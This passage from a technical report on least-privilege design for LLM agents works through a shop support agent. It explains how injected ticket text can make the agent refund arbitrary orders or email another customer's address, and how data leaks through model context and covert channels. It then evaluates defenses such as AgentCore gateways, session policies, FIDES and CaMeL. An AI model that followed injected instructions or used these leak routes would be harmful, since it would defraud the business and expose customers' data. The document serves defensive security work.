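- X(t) is the set of arguments that tool t accepts.
- E(t, x) is everything that calling tool t with arguments x can bring about.

The symbol ⋃ combines all these effects into one set. The agent's role determines T, and each tool's role limits E(t, x), but neither limits X(t). Splitting one shared role into four therefore leaves A unchanged as long as the tools work as intended, because the same calls still have the same effects. The split helps when a tool has a flaw, but it does very little when a sound tool receives a bad request.

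Suppose the shop has 10,000 orders that are still eligible for a refund. `issue_refund` accepts any of their order numbers and pays up to $50 on each, so a misled agent could refund up to 10,000 × $50 = $500,000. At one call a second, this would take less than three hours, and an AgentCore microVM can last eight. The role is set up correctly, and a tool like PrivLess would find no excess permissions because the function uses every permission it has.

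Lowering the limit to $25 would still leave $250,000 exposed and would block many proper refunds. If the software accepted only the order in ticket 4812, the agent could pay out at most $50. The formula also treats each call separately, but tools can do further damage together, for instance when one reads private data and another sends it out.

`issue_refund` can become a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler, because it accepts an order number from the agent and pays under its own authority. The order number doesn't prove that anyone asked for a refund or had the right to. When AWS checks whether `issue_refund` may fetch the payment key, it gets the same result whichever of the 10,000 orders is being refunded.

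Surapani and colleagues describe a longer version of the problem. A user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text requesting a payment. The agent passes the payment request to a finance agent without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. The finance agent calls a payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment service accepts the call. The service can check who is calling but cannot detect that a stranger's message led to the call.

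Hardy proposed capabilities, which would prevent this gap. The agent would hold a token that permits a refund on one order, and a number copied from a ticket would not authorize a refund without that token. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that uses capabilities all the way from the user to the tool.

### Tools that accept any command

Each of the four support tools does one thing, so both its code and its role restrict the agent. For a tool that runs any database query or any command, X(t) is practically any text, so only the role restricts the agent.

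Suppose the shop replaces `read_order` with `run_query`, which sends the agent's query to the order database. The shop can make the role read-only and exclude the staff salary table. But staff ask about different things, such as late parcels and repeat customers, so the role has to cover every table they might ask about. An injection can then make the agent fetch all customers' addresses at once, whereas `read_order` would have returned one order per call.

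Command lines are worse, since a single command can read files, start programs and contact other services. Surapani and colleagues point out that a sandbox can stop a command from wiping the disk but can't determine whether the user's task justifies sending an email. AWS advises developers to run predictable operations such as tests and builds without going through the model, which sometimes removes the need to give the agent a command line.

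If an agent must have a general tool, policies can at least treat the agent's requests differently from a person's. AWS has context keys, which are pieces of information attached to a request, that identify calls made through the agent tools it hosts. A company could let its engineers delete a database themselves but deny the same request when it comes through one of those tools. This would block the worst commands, but someone has to think of them beforehand.

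### Narrowing the agent's authority at five levels

Surapani and colleagues divide least privilege for agents into five levels: tool inventory, invocation, argument, data and delegation. The levels are useful because a company can restrict access well at one level and leave another unrestricted.

The tool inventory is the set of tools the agent can see and call. The agent's role enforces it. For example, a separate agent that only summarises tickets could have `read_ticket` alone. Limiting the inventory makes T smaller but leaves the remaining tools as powerful as before. Surapani and colleagues think the permission systems of the large cloud companies mostly offer about this much control and no more. These systems can permit an agent to call a certain interface, but they can't specify which of the user's tasks justifies the call.

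At the invocation level, the system checks whether the current step needs the tool. Parkinson and colleagues note that an agent with permission to use several tools won't necessarily choose the least powerful one. Part of this check therefore has to be enforced outside the model. For example, the host software could refuse `issue_refund` until `read_order` has returned an order in the same session. That would stop an injection from triggering a refund directly, though the attacker can still tell the agent to read the order first. Choosing the right tools automatically for each request is harder, and there may be no single right answer. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) found more than one minimal set of permissions for 29.8–33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's cloud services.

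The argument level covers the order, recipient, amount or query in a call, and the $500,000 comes from this level. The simplest checks test a value by itself, such as whether an amount is below $50. Better ones compare the value with the shop's records. For example, `issue_refund` could look up ticket 4812, find the order linked to it and reject any other order number.

If the model supplies the ticket number, an injection can make it name other tickets. With 600 open tickets, each linked to a refundable order, the shop could still lose up to 600 × $50 = $30,000. If the host software instead takes the number from the page the staff member has open, the model can't change it. The shop could then remove the order number from the tool's arguments. The model would call `issue_refund` with an amount, and ordinary software would fill in the rest.

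The function can also compare the promised and actual delivery dates. If an injection convinced the agent that an on-time parcel was late, the function would still refuse the refund. This removes the remaining $50 loss in cases where the shop doesn't owe the money. However, staff can no longer use the agent to give a goodwill refund on an on-time parcel unless the shop adds an exception that needs someone's approval. Surapani and colleagues suggest judging such controls by how often they block legitimate requests as well as by how many attacks they stop.

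Some arguments are hard to check. The shop can restrict `send_email` to the customer on the ticket, but the email's text is harder to verify because a proper reply can contain almost anything.

The data level concerns how much of a tool's output reaches the model. The agent needs two dates and a price to decide on a refund. If `read_order` leaves out the customer's address and phone number, no injection can extract them from that result. The function's code has to drop these fields before returning the order, because even a narrow role that can read an order can usually read the whole record.

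### Passing on the user's identity

Delegation means handing authority from one party to another. Surapani and colleagues apply this level mainly to agents that call other agents, where the second agent should receive only the authority its part of the task requires. In the invoice example, the finance agent should never have received permission to pay. The same reasoning applies to the employee who starts the session, because a tool can't take that person's rights into account without identifying them.

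By default, a tool often can't identify the person who made a request. Teleport, which sells access-control software, explains that a Lambda function behind AWS's AgentCore Gateway can identify the gateway that invoked it but not the person behind the request. All users then share one role, so some get too much access or others too little.

If the user's identity travels with the call, the tool or the service behind it can apply both limits:

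`P = R ∩ U`

A call can do only what both the tool's role and the user's own permissions allow. Suppose a staff member handles one region, which has 1,200 of the 10,000 refundable orders. A misled agent working for that person could refund at most 1,200 × $50 = $60,000. The tool's role can therefore be broad enough for all staff without giving each of them all of its access.

Passing on the user's identity mainly guards against users who exceed their own rights, deliberately or not. It helps less against prompt injection, where the attacker uses the rights of someone who does have access. If that person is a supervisor who can refund every order, the figure would return to $500,000.

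The identity also has to come from a source the model can't alter. If the model fills in a `user_id` argument, injected text can make it supply a different ID. AWS makes a similar distinction for AgentCore, which accepts a user's identity either as a signed token or as plain text in a request header. AgentCore checks the token's issuer, signature and expiry but doesn't verify the plain text, so AWS prefers the token for production use.

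In December 2026, AWS also released a preview that gives each agent its own identity and short-lived credentials, so that several agents no longer need to share a role, according to 林 (2026) in *AWS 強化雲端資安 讓 AI Agent 擁有獨立身分憑證*. KBY Technologies' *AWS IAM for Agents, Bedrock Gateway and Greenlight* quotes AWS's description of the goal, which is to give an agent "no more access than the person it's working for". KBY Technologies adds that an agent under a broad role can still do everything that role allows, whatever its identity is called. That seems right, and even access identical to the user's would be far more than an agent needs to summarise one ticket.

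### Checking calls at a gateway

Some checks on tool arguments can run in a gateway in front of the tools, such as AgentCore's, where a prompt injection can't override them. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, companies write the gateway's policies in Cedar, an open-source language for authorization rules. In AWS's example of a $450 refund on order 12345, the gateway builds a request containing the user's identity from a signed token, the name of the refund tool, the gateway and the two arguments. Cedar compares this request with the policies and returns allow or deny. AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example policy that permits refunds only when the user is called John and the amount is under $500.

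According to AWS's *Schema constraints*, the only information about a call that these policies can use is the caller's identity and the tool's input. A policy can cap an amount, but it can't look up ticket 4812 to find the right order. The shop's limit is $50 per order, but a policy can't use records of earlier calls, so it would allow ten $50 refunds on the same order. Only `issue_refund` can enforce the limit, because it can read the order's history.

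There may be a way around the first problem. The gateway makes the facts in a user's signed token available to policies as tags. If the shop's software found the order before the agent started and put its number in the token, a policy could use this condition:

```
when {
  context.input.amount <= 50 &&
  principal.hasTag("order") &&
  context.input.orderId == principal.getTag("order")
}
```

The gateway would then reject every order except the one in the token. Each ticket would need a new token, and the shop's records would have to link the ticket to the order.

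Surapani and colleagues describe a general trade-off in where to place a check. A check close to the model can take more of the task into account, but it is easier to bypass than one close to the resource, which often has only a credential to evaluate. This is a good reason to use both, putting simple limits at the gateway and checks that need the shop's records inside the function.

AWS also now offers help with writing the rules. AWS Greenlight, a preview service, turns a company's guidelines into strict rules and uses mathematical logic to verify that agents will stay within them (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). This verification is only as useful as the rules themselves. If a rule caps each refund at $50 but doesn't specify which order can be refunded, all 10,000 refunds comply with it.

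### One role for the whole gateway

A gateway brings back some of the sharing of permissions that separate roles were meant to remove. AWS's *AGENTSEC03-BP03 Implement least privilege with dynamic boundaries* says each AgentCore Gateway has a single execution role, which should cover only what its targets (the tools or services the gateway connects to) collectively need. AWS's *Set up outbound authorization for your gateway* calls the role's permissions the upper bound on what any authorized caller can do through the gateway, at least for targets that rely on that role.

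How much separation this loses depends on the targets. If the shop's four tools are Lambda functions, the gateway's role only needs permission to invoke them, and each function still runs under its own role, so a flaw in `read_ticket` stays as contained as before. But the shop loses separation between callers. An agent that should only summarise tickets reaches its tool through the same gateway role as the support agent. That role can't stop it from calling `issue_refund`, so a policy at the gateway has to.

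The loss is greater when the gateway calls AWS services directly. AWS's *Core concepts for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway* explains that a company can generate such tools from Smithy models, which are formal descriptions of a service. With no function in between, the gateway's own role must contain all the permissions the tools need, such as reading the bucket and updating the table, so it becomes a shared role like the one in the task-list application. Putting a small Lambda function in front of each service restores the separate roles, but the company then has more functions to maintain.

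For some targets, the gateway can use a different credential. The table lists the options given in AWS's documentation. OAuth is a standard for giving an application limited access to a service, and OpenAPI is a format for describing web interfaces.

| Target | Gateway's shared role | Credential for that target | Caller's or user's identity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lambda function | Yes | No | No |
| Smithy model | Yes | OAuth | No |
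| AWS API Gateway | Yes | API key | No |
| OpenAPI service or MCP server | Yes | OAuth or API key | User consent or token exchange |
| Agent on AgentCore Runtime | Yes | OAuth | Caller's AWS credentials or token |

If the shop connects the payment company and the email provider as OpenAPI services, each receives only its own key. With token exchange, the gateway replaces the user's token with one that works for a single service and identifies both the user and the agent. The service can then apply the user's permissions, which a Lambda target can't do from the gateway's credential alone.

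These separate credentials protect the services from each other more than they protect against an attack on the gateway. In AWS's sample policies, the gateway's role can fetch the keys and tokens for its targets, so someone who took over that role could fetch all of them. AWS therefore recommends separate gateways, each with its own role, for targets that differ in sensitivity. The shop could put `read_ticket` and `read_order` behind one gateway, and `issue_refund` and `send_email` behind another with stricter policies.

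AWS's *Authorization for the default gateway and target created by the AgentCore CLI* states that, by default, the AgentCore CLI gives the gateway's role permission to invoke all Lambda functions. The agent can still call only the tools connected to the gateway, but anyone who stole the role's credentials could invoke every function in the account.

The gateway can check only the calls that pass through it. The shop should therefore replace the agent's permission to invoke the four functions with permission to call only the gateway, and each function's own policy should accept invocations only from the gateway's role. If the agent keeps its old permission, malicious code in its environment can use the agent's credentials to call `issue_refund` directly, and only the checks in the function's code will apply.

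## Can narrowly scoped tools leak data when used together?

Suppose the shop's `read_order` tool can read one order per call and `send_email` can send one message per call, each under its own role with only the permissions it needs. Ticket 4812 contains an instruction to look up order 7731, which belongs to another customer, and email the delivery address to an outside account. The agent makes both calls, and AWS allows them because the first tool may read orders and the second may send email.

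Running each tool in a fresh sandbox doesn't prevent this:

1. `read_ticket` returns the ticket's text and the platform destroys its environment. The text, including the injection, is now in the model's context.
2. The model calls `read_order` for order 7731. The function returns the record, and the platform destroys that environment too. The record is now in the context as well.
3. The model copies the address from its context into a call to `send_email`.

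Data moves between the functions through the model's context, which the host software supplies again before every step, even though the functions never share memory, files or credentials. Kim, Choi and Lee (2025) point out in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* that anything in the context can influence the next action. Measuring how much one passage influenced a particular call is difficult and usually requires access to the model's internals, which most commercial services don't give.

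The shop could stop this attack by making `read_order` accept only the order linked to the open ticket. This restriction wouldn't help if the agent needs to read something the recipient shouldn't see, such as staff notes about the same customer.

### Leaks between serverless functions

Serverless applications had this problem before agents did. Their functions pass results to one another, so a function without internet access can send data to one with internet access.

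Alpernas, Flanagan and colleagues (2018), in *Secure Serverless Computing Using Dynamic Information Flow Control*, built a system called Trapeze that tracks how sensitive data is as it moves between functions. Each invocation gets a security label, usually that of the user who made the request. Software around the function then applies four rules:

- The function can read only data at or below its own label. Other records appear not to exist.
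- Anything it writes gets its label.
- Any function it calls inherits its label.
- It can send data outside only through a channel whose label is at least as high.

If an attacker takes over a function running for a customer called Bob, the function can read Bob's data but can't send it to another customer, Eve. If the function is running for Eve, it can't see Bob's data.

Strict rules would also block some necessary flows, so Trapeze allows exceptions through declassifiers, small trusted functions that release particular information. Alpernas and colleagues tested this on Hello, Retail!, an open-source shop. Only the card company can receive a customer's card details, but a declassifier releases the company's yes-or-no answer to the customer and the shop. The application needed 104 lines of declassifiers and changes to three of its 1,300 lines, not counting the work of moving to Trapeze's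 database.

Trapeze sets a function's label before the function reads anything, because raising the label later can leak data. Alpernas and colleagues showed this by attacking a simpler design, in which reading a secret raises a function's label. The attacker starts 64 copies of a helper function, one for each bit of Bob's secret. A copy reads secret data only if its bit is 1, which raises its label and stops it from sending a message to Eve. Eve works out the secret by seeing which messages are missing. On Lambda, the attack leaked 170 bits a second, enough to leak a 16-digit card number in about a third of a second.

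*Valve* (Datta, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a property website whose functions leak clients' credentials when used together, even though each step is legitimate by itself. One function can read the credentials database but can't reach the internet. An attacker passes the credentials from it through two other functions to a chatbot that can send messages. The Valve system, designed partly for applications that use other people's code, tracks the path of each request. A proxy in each container adds a label for every function and database the request passes through, and rules can refer to those labels.

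Valve generates its first rules from the application's observed behavior. In this example, those rules allow the attacker's path, because the application uses the same connections for ordinary work. The developer has to notice the problem and add a rule that stops the chatbot from sending anything once a request carries the credential database's label. Valve also deletes files that a function changed during an invocation, so an attacker can't leave files in a warm environment for the next request.

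Later in 2020, *Workflow Integration Alleviates Identity and Access Management in Serverless Computing* (Sankaran, Datta and Bates) described Will.IAM, which attaches a role to the request instead of to each function. A graph lists which functions can call which others and what permissions each whole workflow needs. If a request lacks a permission that its workflow will certainly need, Will.IAM rejects it before any function runs. It checks permissions for optional branches when the request reaches them.

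In an example that also uses Hello, Retail!, a configuration mistake lets the function that assigns photographers to products invoke any other function. An attacker exploits it to call the card authorisation function and obtain the whole card registry. Ordinary role checks approve each call separately, but Will.IAM can refuse the second call because no workflow for creating a product leads to card authorisation.

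| System | What it attaches to a request | Added running time |
|---|---|---|
| Trapeze | A label for whose data the request may see | Up to 12.3% for most workloads, but 52% and 92% for two Hello, Retail! workloads |
| Valve | Labels for the functions, databases and files involved so far | 2.8% on average |
| Will.IAM | A role covering the whole workflow | 0.51% on average, 5.2% at worst |

Trapeze's high overhead comes mainly from starting its sandbox, which takes about 100 milliseconds per invocation and matters most for short functions. Valve also added 6.25% to deployment time and 2.35% to shutdown time. Its container images were 97% larger on average and took 51% longer to build, mostly because of the proxy. Will.IAM can save time when many requests are unauthorised. When 30% were, it outperformed the unmodified platform by 22%. But its overhead is low partly because it checks permissions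 and paths without following the data.

None of these systems would work for the support agent without changes. A Valve rule that blocked `send_email` after any request to the order database would stop the attack, but it would also block a reply telling a customer when their parcel will arrive. Will.IAM's graph would connect the model to every tool, so it couldn't distinguish a proper reply from an email leaking a stolen record when both use `read_order` and `send_email`.

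Trapeze depends on each invocation being small and starting clean, because it treats anything a function sends as possibly containing everything the function has read. This rule would soon become too strict in a long agent session. After the agent had read two customers' orders, the system would have to treat every reply as possibly containing both, and the agent couldn't write to either customer.

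These systems don't replace narrow roles, either. Yeboah-Duako and Datta note that Trapeze and Valve track sensitive data but don't directly enforce permission boundaries.

### The lethal trifecta

For agents, the best-known rule about combinations comes from Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. An attacker can easily steal data through an agent that has all three of these:

- access to private data
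- exposure to untrusted content
- a way to communicate externally that could carry the data out

The rule applies to the agent's tools as a set. In the shop, `read_ticket` exposes the agent to untrusted content, `read_order` gives it private data and `send_email` lets it communicate externally. Removing any one of these capabilities breaks the combination. The shop could also let `send_email` write only to the customer on the ticket. Noyan has tested a related approach that forbids certain pairs of permissions.

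Developers can overlook some of the ways an agent can send data out because there are so many. Willison points out that an agent can leak data by loading an image from an attacker's server, or by giving the user a link to click. A single tool can also provide every capability an attacker needs to steal data. GitHub's official tool server could read public issues written by strangers, read private code and create pull requests that exposed that code. Giving the server its own permissions role wouldn't separate these capabilities.

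Willison is sceptical of products that claim to detect 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying different wording. Companies that fixed leaks in their own products usually blocked the route by which data could leave. This is harder when users combine tools from different companies, because no single company controls all the routes.

Real attacks suggest that data movement deserves as much attention as individual permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues examined 11 attacks on agent systems and found that most breached secure information flow, while fewer violated least privilege.

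But the trifecta only covers data theft, and an attacker can get an undeserved refund by sending a ticket to an agent that can call `issue_refund`. As a rule, it's also too broad for a support desk, which has to read strangers' messages, look up their orders and reply. To keep all three capabilities, the shop needs a way to allow some emails and refuse others.

### Deciding the steps before reading the ticket

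One approach is to have the agent plan its tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) explains that text in a tool's result then can't add an action to the plan. It can still change the data that planned actions use. If the plan is to find a company report online and email a summary to the chief executive, an attacker who controls the website can put a malicious link in the email.

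CaMeL, one of the research designs introduced earlier, has the agent write its plan as a program. For a reply to ticket 4812, such a program might look like this:

```
ticket = read_ticket(4812)
order = read_order(ticket_id=4812)
reply = draft_reply(ticket, order)
send_email(to=order.customer_email, text=reply)
```

Here `draft_reply` calls a model that has no tools. Injected text can affect the reply's wording, but the recipient always comes from the order record. Because the plan is code, other software can trace each value's source and destination and check them before the email is sent.

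### How FIDES labels an email

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes FIDES, which Microsoft researchers built. Christodorescu and colleagues group it with CaMeL, but FIDES doesn't need a complete program in advance. Its model chooses one call at a time, and the surrounding software tracks labels and checks each call.

Each value has an integrity label, which records whether an attacker could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label, which can list who may read it. For the shop, the labels might be:

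| Value | Integrity | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of ticket 4812 | Untrusted | Staff and the customer who wrote it |
| Order linked to ticket 4812 | Trusted | Staff and the same customer |
| Order 7731 | Trusted | Staff and the other customer |

When FIDES combines values, the result is untrusted if any of them is untrusted, and only people allowed to read every value may read the result. An email based on ticket 4812 and order 7731 would therefore be untrusted, and only staff could read it.

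FIDES can then apply two rules before a call. A call with consequences must come from trusted information, and everyone who receives data must be allowed to read it:

`recipients ⊆ readers(message)`

Both rules block the attacker's email. The model decided to send it after reading untrusted text, and the outside account isn't permitted to read order 7731.

The first rule would also block a legitimate reply if the model had read the ticket directly, because every later call would depend on untrusted text. FIDES avoids this by hiding untrusted results from the model. It stores the ticket's text in memory and shows the model only a variable name, such as `#read_ticket_0`. The model can pass that variable to another tool without seeing its contents.

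An honest reply would then go through these steps:

1. The model calls `read_ticket` and receives a variable name instead of the text.
2. It calls `read_order` for the order linked to the ticket and reads the trusted fields.
3. It asks a separate model with no tools to draft a reply from the ticket and the order. FIDES stores the draft in another variable and labels it untrusted.
4. It calls `send_email` with the customer's address from the order record and the variable containing the draft.

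The policy can require the call and the recipient to be trusted while allowing untrusted text in the message. The customer may read both the ticket and the order, so FIDES allows the email. If the customer had used the ticket to ask for a reply at a different address, this policy would block the email because the new address comes from untrusted text.

When the next action depends on what the ticket says, the separate model can answer a narrow question, such as whether the customer is complaining about late delivery, and software restricts its answer to yes or no. A policy can let the main model act on that answer. An attacker could falsify the answer but couldn't use it to pass instructions to the main model.

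### Security and completed tasks

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated office, travel, banking and Slack environments. It also has 36 tasks that an attacker tries to make the agent carry out. With OpenAI's GPT-4o and no label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. With the checks on, no attack succeeded against either.

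The count of zero successful attacks depends on how success is defined. AgentDojo's scoring recorded three successes against FIDES with the checks on, all in Slack tasks. Costa and colleagues excluded them after inspecting the results by hand. They made such exclusions because AgentDojo had counted a blocked call as a success, the policy allowed the action, or the attack changed only text.

The table shows how many user tasks GPT-4o completed when there was no attack.

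| Environment | Ordinary agent, no checks | Ordinary agent, with checks | FIDES, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 75.0% | 37.0% | 59.0% |
| Travel | 70.0% | 73.0% | 41.0% |
| Banking | 98.8% | 37.5% | 52.5% |
| Slack | 93.3% | 20.0% | 47.6% |

Costa and colleagues emphasise that, on average across the four environments, FIDES completed 8 percentage points more tasks than an ordinary agent with the same checks. However, an ordinary agent without checks completed about 84% of tasks on average, compared with about 50% for FIDES, and a shop that added FIDES to a working agent would notice that drop.

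The policy itself causes some failures. Many banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the rules are meant to prevent when the file is untrusted. Other failures came from GPT-4o confusing variable names or making unnecessary calls, and a stronger model should make fewer of these mistakes. With o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of travel tasks, and its average lead over an ordinary agent with checks rose to 16 points. Both models are now old, so current ones may fail fewer tasks.

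Costa and colleagues also used the attacks themselves to label the data in this test, marking a field as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This clearly tests whether the rules work when the labels are right, but a company has to label its data without knowing where attacks will come from. If the shop trusted the delivery notes in its order records because they came from its own database, an attacker could place an injection there and FIDES would let the main model read it.

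Prompt Flow Integrity, a system by Kim and colleagues, divides work between a trusted agent and an untrusted agent with fewer privileges. The trusted agent sees an identifier in place of untrusted data, much like a variable in FIDES. On AgentDojo, the system reduced the share of tasks with successful attacks to zero. A combined measure of security and task completion rose from 27.84% for an ordinary agent to 55.67%. The measures and models differ from those used for FIDES, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but both systems blocked the benchmark's attacks and left many tasks unfinished.

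### What can still leak

FIDES controls the data inside a message but not everything the recipient can learn from receiving it. Suppose a staff member tells the agent to check a customer's account and, if it has a fraud warning, ask the courier to stop the parcel. The message contains only "Please stop this parcel", which the courier is allowed to read. But if the courier knows the shop's procedure, they can infer from the request that the account has a fraud warning.

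Costa and colleagues acknowledge that someone who can see which tools the agent calls, and in what order, may be able to infer confidential information from its choices. Preventing this completely would mean blocking almost any publicly visible action after the agent had read something confidential, which they consider too restrictive. FIDES also doesn't try to prevent leaks through timing or the size of network messages.

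One such choice may reveal only one bit, but the attack on Lambda shows that many choices together can reveal much more. An agent would probably leak data much more slowly than that attack did, but even at one bit a second, it would leak a 16-digit card number in less than a minute. The shop could limit how many visible actions in a session depend on confidential data, though a low limit would also interrupt longer jobs.

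Another problem is false or harmful text. In the honest reply above, the ticket can't change the recipient, but it can influence the draft. An injection could make the separate model leave out a refund deadline or link to a fake payment page. Costa and colleagues suggest a stricter policy that also requires the text to be trusted. For a support desk, this would rule out most replies that a model writes from a customer's message, unless staff check them first.

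An attacker may not need to write an instruction to the agent. In an example from Kim and colleagues, a user asks an agent to find a program's installation guide and follow it, and the agent finds a fake guide whose commands install malware. The text looks like an ordinary guide, and following it is what the user asked for. Labels can stop the agent from running commands that come from an untrusted page, but they don't show which guide is genuine. If the user approves an exception to let the installation continue, the protection depends on the user recognising the fake.

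## Can permissions be computed for a single task?

In the attack on order 7731, the agent could fetch another customer's record because its permissions covered every order, even though the staff member had asked about a single ticket. If the agent had only had permissions for that ticket and its order, AWS would have refused the request, and the agent would have had no address to email. To compute such permissions, a system has to turn a sentence into a list of tools, resources and arguments without letting an attacker influence the list.

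### Where AWS puts each limit

In its 2026 guidance on agents, AWS separates several identities involved in one request and gives three of them different kinds of limit:

- The service identity is the role the agent runs under. Broad limits belong here, in the role's policies and its permissions boundary.
- The transaction identity is the set of temporary credentials for one invocation. Limits on a particular operation belong here, mainly in a session policy.
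- The user identity is information about the person, which travels with the call in a token. Limits that depend on the person belong here, and the service that holds the data checks them.

For the shop, the role would keep the agent away from payroll, the user's identity would limit a regional employee to their own region, and the credentials would cover only ticket 4812. The shop would rarely need to change the role but would need new credentials for every task. AWS recommends that these credentials last 15 to 60 minutes, so they may still work after a one-minute task has ended. It also suggests conditions that make stolen credentials less useful, such as accepting them only from the company's own network.

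### A session policy for ticket 4812

Suppose the shop's records link ticket 4812 to order 5530. The agent's role lets it read any ticket, read any order, and invoke `issue_refund` and `send_email`. When the staff member asks for a summary and a refund if delivery was late, the host software requests credentials for the agent's tool calls and attaches this session policy:

```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
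  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::shop-tickets/4812.txt"
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "dynamodb:GetItem",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:dynamodb:us-east-1:111122223333:table/orders",
      "Condition": {
        "ForAllValues:StringEquals": {"dynamodb:LeadingKeys": ["5530"]}
      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
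      "Action": "lambda:InvokeFunction",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:lambda:us-east-1:111122223333:function:issue_refund"
    }
  ]
}
```

The condition in the middle statement restricts the agent to the record whose key is 5530. The agent can do only what the role and the session policy both allow:

| Request | Role allows it | Session policy allows it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read ticket 4812 | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
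| Read ticket 4813 | Yes | No | Refused |
| Read order 5530 | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Read order 7731 | Yes | No | Refused |
| Invoke `issue_refund` | Yes | Yes | Allowed |
| Invoke `send_email` | Yes | No | Refused |
| Delete ticket 4812 | No | No | Refused |

AWS can use the session policy to permit or refuse a call to `issue_refund`, but it doesn't check the order number and amount inside the call against that policy. A misled agent could still request a refund on any of the shop's 10,000 refundable orders, so the function has to check the order number itself.

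The host software should request these credentials from outside the agent's environment. If the environment also holds the role's own credentials, malicious code there can use them to bypass the session policy.

Ordinary software can write the policy for a common request. The support page could have a button for summarising a ticket and refunding a late delivery. The software would copy the ticket number from the open page and the order number from the shop's records into a policy template, and nothing the customer wrote would affect the policy. Requests that staff type in their own words need a system that can interpret them.

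### Predicting permissions from a task description

Noyan tested such a system as a study of access control at an invented company. A permission reaches the agent only if three parts of the system agree:

- A ceiling lists the permissions that each department may have.
- A classifier reads the task description and predicts which permissions the task needs.
- Prohibition rules remove one permission from certain risky pairs.

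The data come from *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* and consist of 600 synthetic requests. Each is labelled with the minimum permissions it needs from a list of 15, such as reading a database or sending email outside the company. Noyan trained the classifier on 500 requests and tested it on the other 100.

The classifier is a version of RoBERTa-large, a language model with 355 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. Training took about 14 minutes on one graphics processor. The classifier gives each permission a confidence score between 0 and 1, and riskier permissions need a higher score. Noyan recommends cutoffs of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

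Noyan compared it with a simple method based on word frequencies and with Claude Haiku 4.5, a general-purpose model given six examples. The table shows the settings for that comparison. Precision is the share of granted permissions that the tasks needed, averaged over the 15 permissions.

| Classifier | Tasks with an over-grant | Tasks with an under-grant | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 33% | 43% | 0.765 |
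| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42% | 11% | 0.842 |
| RoBERTa-large | 23% | 21% | 0.897 |

Noyan prefers RoBERTa-large for security because an attacker can use an over-grant but not an under-grant. But under-grants can also weaken security, because staff who are interrupted often may start approving everything. At the 23% under-grant rate for the ceiling and classifier together, a support desk with 200 requests a day would see 46 of them fail or wait for someone to grant more permissions. AWS warns companies against widening an agent's permissions after errors without checking whether the requests were legitimate.

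Before the experiments, Noyan decided that the system should be used to block tasks only if fewer than 10% of tasks had under-grants and precision was at least 0.90. No setting of either model met both conditions. With stricter cutoffs, RoBERTa-large reached a precision of 0.941, but 27% of tasks had an under-grant. Claude Haiku reduced under-grants to 10% of tasks, with a precision of 0.697.

A better list of permissions might help more than a better classifier. Permission to read the database accounted for a quarter of all over-grants. It covers both harmless and sensitive data, so Noyan proposes splitting it by sensitivity. Noyan also estimates that using a fixed list instead of the classifier to decide about external email would raise precision from 0.915 to 0.940 and reduce under-grants from 21% to 18% of tasks.

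The sample also limits the findings. The training and test requests come from the same six departments, so the classifier may have learned what each department usually needs rather than how to interpret a request. With only 100 test requests, a few difficult ones can noticeably change the percentages, and none of the requests came from an attacker.

### What the removal score measures

Let `G` be the permissions a system grants, `N` the permissions the task needs and `U` all 15 permissions. With `w` adding up the risk weights of a set, the measures are:

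`over-grant = G − N`

`under-grant = N − G`

`removal score = w(U − G) / w(U)`

The removal score doesn't contain `N`, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. The department ceiling scored 27.9%, the classifier alone 84.2%, and the two together 84.4%. The 0.2-point gain over the classifier alone came from two tasks in which the ceiling mistakenly removed a permission that the classifier had granted and the task needed.

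Noyan's figures also allow a rough estimate of a perfect classifier's score. Out of a total permission weight of 31, the real classifier left an average of 4.89 in place. Of that, 0.53 was unnecessary, so tasks kept 4.36 of what they needed. Since 21% of tasks also lost at least one permission they needed, and the lightest permission has a weight of 1, the average need was at least 4.57. A perfect classifier would therefore score at most (31 − 4.57) / 31, or about 85.3%. The real one came within about a point of that even though it kept some unnecessary permissions and removed some needed ones, so the removal score is a poor measure of accuracy once a system is reasonably strict.

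### Rules against pairs of permissions

Noyan's prohibition rules resemble Willison's lethal trifecta, but each rule restricts a combination of two permissions rather than three. Unless the company's policy exempts the department, an agent that can read the database can't also make web requests or send external email, and an agent that can read uploaded files can't also make web requests.

The rules added nothing when the classifier worked normally, because it never granted a forbidden pair. To see whether they would help if the classifier failed, Noyan applied them to the department ceilings alone. They had no effect in three departments and reduced the weighted permissions of the others at a considerable cost:

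| Department | Reduction in weighted permissions | Legitimate tasks newly blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 11.5% | 6.0% |
| Security | 11.5% | 22.2% |
| Data and Analytics | 13.6% | 31.1% |

Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would not have used both permissions in a pair. For example, every department's ceiling includes reading uploaded files, so the rule took web requests away from analysts who didn't intend to open an upload. Noyan suggests blocking one permission only after the agent has used the other. This should allow nearly all of the blocked tasks to run, but Noyan has not yet tested it.

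### A new agent for each task

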